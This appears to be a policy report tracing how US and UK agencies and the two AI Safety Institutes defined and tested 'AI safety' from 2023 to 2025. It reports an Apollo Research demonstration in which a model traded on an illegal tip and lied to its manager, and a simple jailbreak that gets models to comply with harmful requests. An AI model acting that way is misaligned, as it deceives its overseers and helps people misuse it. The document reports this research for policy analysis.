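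Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, began with cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons. She agreed that these "existential" threats were profound and demanded global action. She then described four harms that were already happening and asked whether they were not existential for the people concerned:

- an older man loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm;
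- an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs;
- a young father goes to prison because of biased facial recognition;
- people cannot tell fact from fiction because of AI-generated disinformation.

She argued that to define AI safety, governments had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions. They had to manage all of these "to make sure that AI is truly safe". The civil society groups had made nearly the same argument in their letter to Rishi Sunak two days earlier, which also used the phrase "truly safe".

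Biden's order had dealt with all four of Harris's examples, but in different sections. The healthcare algorithm falls under the health tasks in section 8. Facial recognition falls under section 7, where Biden told the Attorney General to report on AI in criminal justice, including police surveillance. Deepfakes and disinformation come closest to the work on synthetic content in section 4, which is the order's safety section. The order therefore already covered, under safety, two of the harms that Harris presented as additions to the usual safety agenda.

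Her speech is easier to reconcile with the order if by "safety" she meant the aim of the whole order, not only of section 4. She began her list of the order's measures with the healthcare programme, describing it as national reporting on "the unsafe use of AI" in hospitals. She then listed tools for identifying AI-generated content, followed by the reports from developers. She also announced the US AI Safety Institute in the same speech.

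Harris's speech had no legal effect and did not change how the order divided up the work, but it shows that the US government was not united behind the narrow agenda at Bletchley. Harris had practical reasons to argue for a wider one. Her administration had just published a long list of tasks on civil rights, jobs and privacy, and it wanted other countries to treat its policies as a model.

### How federal agencies defined safety

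#### The NIST framework

A federal definition of "safe" already existed when Biden signed the order. NIST had published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, in January 2023. The framework treats safety as one of several traits of trustworthy AI. According to NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from it, a trustworthy system is:

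- valid and reliable;
- safe;
- secure and resilient;
- accountable and transparent;
- explainable and interpretable;
- privacy-enhanced;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST took its definition of "safe" from an international technical standard. A system is safe if, "under defined conditions", it does not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment". NIST gave the highest priority to risks of serious injury or death and advised AI developers to learn from safety work in transport and healthcare. Its suggestions include simulations, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut a system down.

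Fairness is a separate trait in the framework, concerned with equality, equity and discrimination. An AI system can be safe but unfair. Software that rejects loan applicants because of their race, for example, is unfair but puts nobody in physical danger. A system can also be both unfair and unsafe, like the algorithm that misses heart attacks in women and so endangers their health.

NIST's framework may help explain the order's title. Biden cited the framework several times, including in his principle on civil rights, and told NIST to write a companion guide on generative AI. In the framework, "trustworthy" is a broad term that covers safety, security, privacy and fairness. If the title uses the words the same way, "safe" and "secure" refer to particular qualities and "trustworthy" covers nearly everything else in the order. This reading isn't in the order's text, but it would explain why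 the order discusses discrimination at length and puts little of that discussion under safety.

For operators of critical infrastructure, the Department of Homeland Security adopted NIST's definition. Its *Mitigating AI Risk* added that safety means reducing the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected ones. NIST is now revising its framework, after the Trump administration told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

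#### The budget office's two categories

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, had to turn the order's phrase "rights or safety" into rules for federal agencies. Its draft, published on the day of Harris's speech, already had separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety (OMB, 2023). The final memo, M-24-10, followed on 28 March 2024, the order's 150-day deadline.

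Under OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), AI counts as "safety-impacting" if the actions it takes, or the decisions that mainly rest on its output, could "significantly impact the safety of" any of four things:

- human life or well-being, including injury, workplace hazards, harassment or abuse, and mental health;
- the climate or environment;
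- critical infrastructure, including the infrastructure for voting;
- strategic assets, including valuable property and classified information.

"Rights-impacting AI" is AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or organisation, with "a legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect" on one of three things:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- equal opportunities, such as fair access to education, housing, credit and jobs;
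- access to essential government services.

The first definition is circular, since it explains "safety-impacting" by an impact on safety. The term's meaning comes mostly from the list, which goes further than NIST's. It counts harassment, harm to mental health and damage to voting infrastructure as safety matters, for example.

OMB also listed uses that agencies had to presume fell into each category. The safety list includes AI that controls dams, power grids, vehicles and workplace robots. The rights list includes AI that screens job applicants or tenants, scores credit or predicts crime. One long entry on medicine, covering diagnosis, treatment and the allocation of care, appears word for word on both lists. So federal officials again found the distinction hard to maintain in healthcare.

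The memo required agencies to follow minimum practices for both kinds of AI by 1 December 2024 or stop using the systems, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. It applied regardless of a model's size, and OMB wrote that "no system should be considered too simple to qualify". The memo would therefore cover the hiring software in the table above if a federal agency used it, even though the software's developer had nothing to report under section 4. The memo did not apply to private employers using the same software, or to agencies using AI as part of a national security system.

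#### The national security memorandum

The White House first defined "AI safety" on 24 October 2024, a year after the order, in a memorandum on AI and national security that Biden had requested (White House, 2024). The memorandum uses the order's definitions and adds several more. It defines AI safety as the ways in which people and organisations reduce "the potential for harm to individuals and society". The harm may come from "malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents, and unintended behavior" of AI models, from the systems that contain them, or from the ways people use them. The memorandum defines AI security separately, as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and damage.

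This definition is close to Harris's meaning and to the British definition of 2023. Under it, a hiring tool that discriminates by accident would count as a safety problem, either as a failure or as unintended behaviour. Using the tool for a purpose it did not suit would be misapplication. But the definition applied only "for the purposes of this memorandum", so it had no effect on M-24-10, which still classed hiring software under rights. By the end of 2024, federal documents disagreed about whether discrimination was a safety problem. NIST treated it as a matter of fairness and OMB mainly as a matter of rights, while the national security memorandum defined safety in a way that could include it.

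### What replaced the order's rules

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which also cancelled a series of Biden's other orders and actions. The opening section of the new order condemns "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a corrupting influence on government. The administration reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House in a letter of 17 March, published as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). It did so under two laws on emergency powers, presumably because Biden had relied on such powers for the planned rules on foreign cloud customers.

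OMB's memo lasted a little longer, until 3 April 2025, when OMB replaced it with memo M-25-21 under a new order from Trump on AI. The AI in Government Act, which Congress passed in 2020, required OMB to give agencies some guidance. Congress had not similarly required the reports from AI developers, which depended on a president choosing to use the Defense Production Act to demand them.

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) merges the two categories into one, "high-impact AI". The term covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

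- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets or resources.

Federal agencies therefore no longer had to decide whether a harm concerned rights or safety, which probably made a diagnostic tool, for example, easier to classify. Agencies still had to test high-impact systems before using them, assess their effects on civil rights, and give people a way to appeal where appropriate. They had a year to comply or stop using a system.

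The new definition is narrower in some respects. It no longer lists the climate and environment, or mentions harassment, mental health or "equal opportunities". Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the new list of presumed uses also omits election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent, but it finds more continuity than change overall. Friedler (2026) likewise treats both memos as civil rights protections, and traces them to earlier work by academics, campaigners and officials on the harms of AI.

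These protections survived, somewhat surprisingly given how Trump had described diversity policies in January. Biased hiring software still counted as a serious risk when it determined access to employment, and agencies still had to plan how they would prevent "unlawful discrimination". OMB also kept the word "safe", telling agencies to prioritize AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient".

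## What was the UK AI Safety Institute set up to study, and what did it test?

The UK AI Safety Institute opened on 2 November 2023 with a wider definition of safety than NIST's and a plan to test for societal harms as well as dangerous capabilities. But most of the test results it published before February 2025, when it changed its name, were about misuse, weak safeguards and AI systems acting on their own. It published much less on societal harms, mainly a small study of bias, and later gave some grants to outside researchers in this area.

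### The mission and the definitions

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team that ministers had announced in April 2023 and given an initial £100 million. It took over the taskforce's safety work, while the science department kept the jobs of finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening the UK's own AI capabilities. In the founding paper, the UK government promised to keep the taskforce's annual funding at its 2024–25 level until the end of the decade if the institute could show it still needed the money.

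The UK AI Safety Institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from fast, unforeseen progress in AI. To do this, it would test advanced AI systems, research safety, and share information among governments, companies, academics and the public.

The mission's focus on surprise favours work on new capabilities, even though the definition of safety in the same paper does not. People would be surprised if a new model could suddenly plan a cyberattack. Few researchers would be surprised by recruitment software that favours men, even though it is harmful.

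That definition is "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI". Officials took nearly all of it, including the wide range of harms it covers, from their introduction to the Bletchley summit. They added the word "understanding" to the definition and "social" to its list of types of harm.

The word "understanding" suits a research body. The institute could not order companies to do anything, so it could prevent harm only by informing people who had that power. Including "understanding" in the definition means that measuring a harm counts as safety work even if nobody knows how to reduce it. Adding "social" probably changed less, because the summit's definition already covered almost any type of harm, but it did make it harder to argue that discrimination or a loss of public trust was outside the institute's subject.

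The paper defines AI security separately, as protecting AI models and systems from attacks that could disrupt, damage, steal or leak them. Both safety and security were "in scope". Under these definitions, a spy who copies a company's model causes a security problem, while a criminal who uses the model to write malware causes a safety problem. In 2025, ministers began to use "security" for both kinds of problem.

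### The four areas for testing

The founding paper lists four areas that early evaluations would "likely" cover. One is "dual-use" capabilities, which people can use for good or harm.

| Area | What the institute planned to examine |
| --- | --- |
| Dual-use capabilities | Help with cybercrime, biological or chemical science, persuasion, large disinformation campaigns and obtaining weapons |
| Societal impacts | Psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation and persuasion, biased outputs and reasoning, systemic discrimination, and effects on democracy and trust in institutions |
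| System safety and security | Ways to break a model's safeguards, poorly protected model weights, and possible remedies |
| Loss of control | A system's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself, adapt to people's attempts to intervene, or help create more powerful AI |

Officials were more confident about some of these problems than others. They expected existing societal harms to increase as AI spread, and stated flatly that safeguards could not stop determined people from misusing the AI of the time. They wrote only that there "may be a risk" of losing control of AI. The UK government's press release for the launch, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, likewise describes humanity losing control of AI completely as the "most unlikely but extreme risk", in a range that begins with "social harms like bias and misinformation".

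The four areas are narrower than the definition of safety, which includes economic harm. In her foreword, Michelle Donelan warned that AI could change labour markets faster than any earlier technology and concentrate power in the hands of a few, but none of the four areas covers job loss or market power. Officials expected to add areas as the institute grew.

The paper also gives a reason to expect more work on misuse than on bias. Officials argued that only governments could run national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge, and they wanted the institute to concentrate on research that others could not or would not do. But for societal impacts, they named several British organisations and research programmes whose work the institute could build on, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

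This was a sensible way to avoid duplication, but it made problems such as bias harder to catch before a model's release. The institute expected to test models before release, whereas officials acknowledged that academics and civil society groups often had no access to the development of advanced AI. Groups without early access could study a biased chatbot only once it was on the market, so they could not warn its maker beforehand.

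### The limits of the mandate

The institute's scope included "highly capable general-purpose AI models" and narrow AI with "high potential for harm". Officials wrote that this matched the scope of the Bletchley summit. They did not explain how to measure potential for harm. A tool for designing proteins might qualify because one misuse could be disastrous, and so might software that screens job applicants, because thousands of employers use it, although each rejection does limited damage. Officials probably had systems like the protein tool in mind, as with the similar clause in the Bletchley Declaration.

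Because the institute was not a regulator, its founding paper defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment that "does not constitute a pass/fail test". The results did not determine whether a company could release a model.

Companies could also decide how much the institute saw. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Rishi Sunak got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to agree to early access in May 2023, before anyone had worked out the technical details. British officials then asked for the models' weights. The companies refused because they feared other governments would demand the same, and officials settled for sending questions to models on the companies' computers.

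That raised the problem that companies could watch the tests and perhaps adjust their models to pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the institute's tests, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that testers could work within this restriction by asking about a harmless virus, since a model that gives detailed help with that could do the same with a dangerous one.

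By January 2025 the institute had tested at least three leading models before their release: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It sometimes worked with its US counterpart. Irving acknowledged that the science of evaluations was too weak to rule out every risk, and thought some necessary experiments could be done only inside the companies.

### A narrower plan in February 2024

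The institute published a more detailed plan three months after its launch. Hogarth (2024), the institute's chair, announced in a progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, that it had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before release. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) followed four days later. Both documents list four areas: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards.

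These are roughly the founding paper's four areas under new names, but two had changed. Work on misuse would now cover only chemical and biological capabilities and cyberattacks. The founding paper had also listed disinformation campaigns, but they were no longer a priority under that heading.

The description of societal impacts had become vaguer. The institute would study how interacting with AI affects people and what they use it for, at home and at work. The description did not mention bias, discrimination, privacy or democracy, though it was broad enough to include them. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, joined to lead the work. The institute planned to concentrate on psychological effects and "epistemic" ones, meaning effects on what people know and believe.

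The institute said it chose to start with risks that were "both significant and plausible" and for which it had the right staff or partners. It was also surveying other risks and planned to work on them later.

It would use four kinds of test:

- **Automated questions.** Researchers put large sets of questions to a model to get a rough idea of its abilities.
- **Red-teaming.** Experts spend time with a model, exploring what it can do and trying to break its safeguards.
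- **Human uplift studies.** Researchers measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task, compared with tools such as web search.
- **Agent evaluations.** Researchers test systems that can make plans and use tools with little supervision.

Red-teaming and automated questions can also reveal bias. Uplift studies are better suited to misuse, since they measure whether AI makes someone better at a harmful task. They may miss bias in a lender's model, which can discriminate without helping anyone do anything new.

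#### The career-advice experiment

The February paper includes three case studies on misuse, bias and autonomous systems, based on demonstrations for the Bletchley summit. The bias case study is the institute's clearest early work on a societal harm.

In the first part, researchers repeated an earlier study of AI image generators, using newer models. Image quality had improved, but the stereotypes remained. Some models responded to the prompt "a poor white person" with pictures of people who mostly did not look white.

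In the second part, which was new, researchers invented profiles of teenagers with different academic interests, hobbies and personalities, and had a language model act as each teenager's friend and recommend a career. They tested whether the advice depended on the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class. For one teenager interested in French and history, the model's recommendations depended heavily on the parents' wealth.

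| Parents | Recommended diplomat | Recommended historian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affluent | 93% | 4% |
| Less affluent | 13% | 74% |

The design was good because it connected bias to a concrete outcome: such advice could affect what children from poorer families earn if they follow it. The evidence is still limited, because the percentages come from a single profile that the institute chose as an example, and it did not report an average over all the profiles. The percentages also don't show whether real teenagers would follow the advice.

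The experiment also makes it harder to excuse the lack of later work on bias by saying that bias is difficult to test. It required only invented profiles and the ability to question a model many times, with no classified knowledge or access to the model's weights. Some other societal harms are much harder to test, but the institute had shown that it could measure at least one kind of discrimination in a laboratory.

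#### Misuse and autonomous systems

The case study on misuse was broader, and its results were mixed. Working with the security company Trail of Bits, the institute found a limited number of tasks in a cyberattack where a language model might help a novice. Experts made this judgement without comparing how novices performed with and without a model. In many cases, models gave users about as much information as a web search. Models could also coach users through problems, which a search engine cannot do, but they were often wrong.

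The trend was clearer. Between 2021 and 2023, the accuracy of language models on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60%.

Outside groups did much of the work on autonomous systems. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, put a model in charge of a fictional company's investments and gave it an inside tip that was illegal to use. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and then frequently lied to its manager about it. The institute cautioned that nobody could estimate from this single demonstration how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

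### The results of May 2024

Shortly before the Seoul summit, the UK AI Safety Institute published *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, which reports the results of its first public tests of five language models. The institute identified the models only by colour and did not run every test on all five.

| Subject | Test | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry and biology | More than 600 unpublished questions written by experts | Most models did about as well as human experts |
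| Cyberattacks | 105 hacking puzzles, including 83 for school pupils and 12 for university students | The best models solved more than half of the school puzzles but struggled with the university ones |
| Autonomous work | Computing tasks, from under an hour to 20 hours of work for a human expert | Two models completed 20–40% of the short tasks; none completed a long one |
| Safeguards | Harmful requests, with and without simple attacks | Under attack, every model tested complied with almost every request at least once in five attempts |

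The science questions were fairly demanding. The human experts had PhDs or relevant work experience, could search the web, and had up to an hour for each question. But answering a question is much easier than making a weapon. The institute planned to study longer scientific tasks and to run randomised trials of how much AI helps people.

The results on safeguards were the most worrying. Without an attack, most models refused most harmful requests, though one complied with up to 28% of the requests in the institute's private set. The attacks were simple. To illustrate the general technique, the institute gave the example of telling a model to begin its reply with words such as "Sure, I'm happy to help". The attacks made little difference to the accuracy of models' answers to harmless questions on similar subjects, so the answers to harmful questions were probably still useful to an attacker.

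None of these tests concerned bias, privacy, persuasion or democracy. The institute based its plans for further tests on its "highest-priority risk scenarios", and those plans cover the four subjects in the table. Near the end of the post, the researchers say that studying AI's direct effects on users is important and that such research was under way.

Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* quotes an ambition to develop evaluations "with an emphasis on national security-related risks". That emphasis fits the results better than the list in the founding paper does.

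### How much of the work was about society?

Misuse, safeguards and autonomy clearly outweighed societal impacts in the work that the institute published, though it is hard to measure by how much. One rough guide is a list of research posts on the UK AI Safety Institute website, apparently from early 2025. Judging by their short descriptions, the 18 posts divide as follows:

- One is wholly about a societal question: whether people want AI to be more human-like.
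- At least seven are mainly about misuse, safeguards or autonomy. They include the May results, a paper on offensive cyber capabilities, and a plan for making the case that future systems will stay under control.
- The others mostly describe methods, software and events, or cover several kinds of risk. Two of them, the February account with its bias study and the International AI Safety Report, deal partly with societal harms.

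The exact numbers matter little, because a count of posts gives a short announcement the same weight as a year's research. But the introduction to the list supports the same conclusion. It describes the institute's evaluations as covering cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous capabilities and safeguards, and mentions "societal resilience" only as a subject of research.

The institute's unpublished work may have been broader than what it published. By November 2024 it had evaluated 16 models. In *Our First Year*, its director, Oliver Ilott, and chief technology officer, Jade Leung, listed "the impacts on society" among the subjects of its tests. They wrote that the institute could not publish all its results because some contained sensitive material. TIME also reported that researchers were testing whether AI could manipulate users by changing their beliefs or getting them to act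 in certain ways.

A better explanation for the gap than secrecy is that the institute chose to put other problems first. It published more about biology than about biased career advice, even though details of how a model helps with a biological weapon are far more sensitive. Ilott and Leung wrote that it particularly focused on "the gravest of risks", which they considered a responsibility of governments. Unlike the founding paper, they described its mission as giving governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems".

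### Grants for "systemic AI safety"

On 22 May 2024, two days after the test results appeared, the UK AI Safety Institute acknowledged in *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) that it had so far concentrated on how AI models themselves "could be misused or cause inadvertent harm". But the danger to people also depends on the systems and infrastructure around a model, and the institute now wanted to fund research on those.

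Donelan announced up to £8.5 million for the programme at the Seoul summit. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* states that the grants would "broaden the Institute's remit". The founding paper had already included societal impacts in that remit, so the phrase suggests that officials had come to see the institute's job more narrowly.

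The UK AI Safety Institute's call for proposals, *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, defines the new field as understanding and reducing "the broader societal risks associated with AI deployment, beyond the capabilities of individual models". An ordinary evaluation might test whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, while research on systemic safety would examine how vulnerable the grid is and how to protect it. It might also study the platforms that spread fake images instead of the models that make them. The call also invited work on changes in the labour market, which the founding paper's four areas did not include.

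The first phase offered £4 million for about 20 projects of up to £200,000 each, according to Think Digital Partners' *Government announces research programme to drive AI safety* (2024). Applications closed on 26 November 2024, and the institute planned to make the first awards in February 2025.

More than 300 teams applied. The winners are listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, which appeared after the change of name. They included:

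- a project at the Alan Turing Institute on AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents;
- a project on the risk that AI could work out where someone is from a photograph;
- a project at Queen Mary University of London on what workers need to know to counter AI risks;
- a project on overseeing language models in medicine;
- several projects on how AI agents behave when they compete or cooperate.

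The grants added disinformation, privacy and employment to the institute's programme. None of the 20 project titles mentions bias or discrimination, although both could easily arise in the projects on healthcare, courts and public services. The institute described the employment research as focusing more on workers' skills and training than on job losses.

The whole grant programme would come to only about a twelfth of the £100 million the institute had started with. The grants paid for outside research, so they did not mean that the institute would test each new model for societal harms.

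### Critics and the government's reply

Five days before Donelan announced the grants, the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the AI Safety Institute's whole approach in *Safety first?* (2024), which argues that testing a model's capabilities cannot establish whether the products built on it are safe. The criticism drew on conversations with dozens of people who worked on AI evaluations or on safety in other industries.

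One objection was that a company can change a model after the tests, and even a small change may override its safety features. Another was that the methods of the time were better suited to some risks than others and were particularly poor at assessing effects on minority groups. The most basic objection, which Davies and Birtwistle had raised before the Bletchley summit, was that a system's safety depends on where people use it. Regulators can judge a cancer drug because they know roughly who will take it and why, but a general-purpose model might be used in a school, a bank or a hospital.

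If a hospital and a bank build tools on the same model, testing the model's knowledge of chemistry won't tell either of them whether its tool treats women fairly. The critics therefore wanted the institute to work with each industry's regulators and to look at risks from systems that were "not necessarily 'frontier'". They also wanted new laws that would give the institute access to models and training data, and let it and other regulators block unsafe releases.

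Much of this seems right, but it is a better argument for adding tests than against the existing ones. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, that matters wherever someone uses it, and testing the model itself is a reasonable way to find out. The argument about context is much stronger for bias. The grants partly addressed it by funding research in particular settings such as healthcare and transport. They were probably not a response to the critics, since officials could hardly have planned the programme in five days.

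A House of Lords committee also complained of narrowness, but wanted a different remedy. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee found government policy on language models too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety". It was criticising the policy as a whole, not only the institute. It wanted ministers to do more to promote the benefits of AI, while also dealing with near-term security and societal risks. The committee considered fears about human extinction exaggerated and wanted better protection against discrimination, but it also recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk models.

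Donelan (2024) replied on 17 April that getting the balance right was "a key priority". She pointed to the institute's 30 technical experts, its partnerships with ethicists and researchers who study society, and its plans to recruit more people who could combine technical and social expertise. Her reply is some evidence that the institute intended to broaden its work, but the test results published a month later included none on societal impacts.

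Progress towards the legal powers the critics wanted was slow. Labour, which won the July 2024 election, had promised binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful models. In November Ilott and Leung welcomed government plans to give the institute a basis in law, but by mid-January 2025 the promised rules had not reached Parliament.

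## What was the US AI Safety Institute set up to study, and what did it test?

Much like its British counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) began with a broad view of safety that included harms to individual rights, then spent its first year mostly on misuse and national security. The American case is easier to follow because the institute's director explained her reasons in public and the White House wrote down which tests it wanted. By the end of 2024 the institute had published results for two models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The results cover biology, hacking, software development and, for Claude only, the strength of the model's safeguards.

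### A safety body without regulatory powers

The government created the institute to support the work that Biden's executive order had assigned to the Commerce Department, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). NIST, part of that department, had to write guidelines and benchmarks for AI capabilities that could cause harm, and it gives cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. The institute's first tasks therefore came from the order's section on safety.

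NIST develops measurements and technical standards, and it cannot make a company test a product or delay a release. The order imposed one requirement on AI developers, to report on the largest models, but the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, was in charge of that and had still not finished its rules in July 2024.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly the institute's first director on 7 February 2024, as Husch Blackwell's *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* reports. Kelly had helped write the executive order while working at the White House. The institute's head of safety was Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of the models' answers.

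The day after Kelly's appointment, Raimondo announced a consortium to support the institute. It grew to more than 280 companies, universities and civil society groups. Its five working groups covered generative AI risks, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. None was specifically about discrimination or privacy, although the group on generative AI risks could have discussed both.

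Kelly described the institute's lack of regulatory power as an advantage. In an interview on 31 July 2024, published by the think tank CSIS as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), she argued that only a nimble organisation could keep up with the technology. She also thought companies had reason to cooperate because a serious accident could hold back the whole industry. Her interviewer, Gregory Allen, suggested that a bank might ask its AI supplier whether it followed the institute's guidance, and Kelly agreed. Voluntary guidance could influence the market in that way, but only on the subjects it covered.

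### Individual rights in the strategic vision

The institute's strategic vision of 21 May 2024 describes AI safety as a field that includes the reliability of AI systems, their interpretability (how well people can work out why a model behaves as it does), and harms to "individual rights, national security and public safety". The vision lists the lack of accepted definitions as one of the problems the institute had to solve.

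Biden's order had mostly kept rights and safety under separate headings. The institute named individual rights as part of safety, which moved it closer to Kamala Harris's position in London. Under the institute's wording, software that rejects job applicants because of their race could count as a safety problem, since it plausibly harms their individual rights.

The rest of the vision supports that reading less. NIST summarises the vision's two principles as saying that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The problems it identifies include a lack of standard metrics for frontier AI, underdeveloped testing methods, and poor coordination within and between countries. These are a standards agency's concerns, and the metrics problem is specifically about frontier models. The three goals are general enough to fit almost any definition of safety.

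Kelly was more specific three weeks later, in a presentation on 11 June. NIST published her slides with those of Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*. Kelly planned a new government capacity to test frontier models directly, with an "initial focus" on capabilities that could threaten national security. The word "initial" left open the possibility of covering rights later, but she gave no date or condition for widening the focus.

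NIST was also working on discrimination in hiring, but as a matter of good practice for organisations that use AI, separately from the institute's model tests. Elham Tabassi, the agency's chief AI advisor, listed a guide to inclusive hiring among its work for July 2024. The guide was to supplement NIST's voluntary risk management framework, which treats fairness and safety as separate traits.

### The advisory committee's "expansive" safety

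The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president and the White House, gave the institute very different advice. The committee's members came from universities, a trade union federation and companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. It heard from two expert panels in March 2024 and published its conclusions on safety that May in *Findings & Recommendations* (2024).

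The committee found that an AI system can be unsafe in two ways. It can make a technical error, as when a self-driving car fails to recognise people with darker skin as pedestrians. It can also work as designed and still cause harm, as when a criminal uses a language model to write a convincing phishing message. The car's error is both a case of bias and a physical danger, and it is hard to see how engineers could fix the danger without dealing with the bias.

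Committee members also cited the 1907 collapse of the Quebec Bridge and the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as failures of organisations as well as technology. Like the Ada Lovelace Institute, which criticised the British institute that month, they thought that testing a model on its own could not show whether it was safe.

The committee concluded that "AI safety is expansive", covering systems with low and high capabilities and risks in the near and long term. It includes both known harms, such as discrimination, and the possible use of AI in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The committee thought the evidence for catastrophic risks was "for now, largely speculative", but still considered preparing for them part of safety.

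This scope is broader than the British institute's. The committee recommended that the US institute write evaluation standards for "relatively low-capability automated decision systems". A simple program that ranks job applicants would qualify. The committee also recommended that the standards cover technical failures, the harms of advanced models and the wider effects of AI on society.

The committee made this recommendation because the institute's idea of safety was likely to become the industry's too, since Biden's order had told NIST to promote standards the industry could agree on. If the institute's standards covered only biological weapons and hacking, a company could meet all of them and still sell a chatbot that discriminates.

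#### What the 86% figure measures

According to the committee, 86% of all evaluations of generative AI looked at what a system can do, not at how people interact with it or how it affects society. In a footnote, the committee cites *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, an October 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, and testimony from William Isaac, a researcher at Google DeepMind. The paper appeared just before the UK and US announced their institutes, so the figure doesn't include the institutes' own evaluations.

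The 86% figure supports the committee's narrower point that few researchers were looking at what happens once people start using AI. It doesn't show how many evaluations concerned bias, because it sorts them mainly by method. A researcher can test for bias by questioning a model in a laboratory, as the British institute did with its career-advice experiment, without studying real users. The figure also counts each evaluation equally, though they may differ greatly in size and quality.

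The committee wanted more money for such research from NIST, the institute and other agencies, but named no amount. It also did not rank the many harms it listed. Its report argued well against defining safety narrowly, but gave the institute, a new organisation with few staff, little help in deciding what to test first.

### Why Kelly started with frontier models

In her July interview, Kelly gave three main reasons for the institute's choice. The first was the executive order, which she described as the institute's "origin story". The second was that other agencies already covered many uses of AI, such as lending and employment decisions, and had powers to deal with them. The third was that frontier models and the work of examining them were both new.

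Kelly's remaining reason was that the institute could draw on expertise that companies and universities could not easily match. It could call on cyberattack specialists from the defence and intelligence agencies, and biological risk specialists from the departments of energy, health and homeland security. She called dealing with risks to national security and public safety "a pretty core government function". British officials had used a similar argument in their institute's founding paper.

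The point about expertise is strong because a private company can hire biologists but cannot see classified intelligence about who is trying to make a weapon and what is stopping them.

Testing models for bias would not have duplicated the work of existing regulators, who usually encounter a biased tool after it has started rejecting people. The institute, like its British counterpart, expected to examine models before release, including some on which many banks and employers would later build their tools.

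The reporting duty in Biden's order applied to models above a computing threshold, but Kelly said the institute would also look at smaller models if they showed a substantial increase in capabilities. She mentioned Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o as examples. This widened the range of models the institute would test, but it would still test for the same harms.

### Draft guidance on misuse

On 26 July 2024, the institute released its first major guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), as a draft for public comment. The draft uses the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model and covers only the risk that people will deliberately use such a model to cause harm.

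The draft recommends that a developer start by writing "threat profiles". Each one identifies a type of attacker, the harmful task the attacker wants to carry out, and the model's abilities that would help. One profile might describe a criminal with little technical skill who wants to break into a hospital's network and needs help finding flaws in its software. The developer would then:

1. estimate how much damage the attack could do, and how much easier the model would make it than tools the criminal already has;
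2. predict the new model's abilities before building it, by comparing it with existing models;
3. decide how much risk would be unacceptable, taking the model's benefits into account;
4. protect the model from theft, and test whether it really has the abilities in question;
5. release it only once the risk is under control, and watch for misuse afterwards.

The draft also says developers should publish information about these steps. It acknowledges difficulties, including that a model's performance in a test may reveal little about real danger. An attacker may also need equipment or materials that no chatbot can provide.

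The draft would not apply if the same hospital used the model to diagnose patients and the model missed heart attacks in women, because nobody would be misusing it. The institute called "bias, discrimination, and hallucination" important but said the draft did not address them. It referred developers to NIST's risk management framework and to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from Biden's White House.

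Besides national security risks, the guidance covers models that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. These harms to individuals were already happening. The institute included them because people cause them deliberately, which suggests that the draft's scope depended more on intent than on the scale of the harm.

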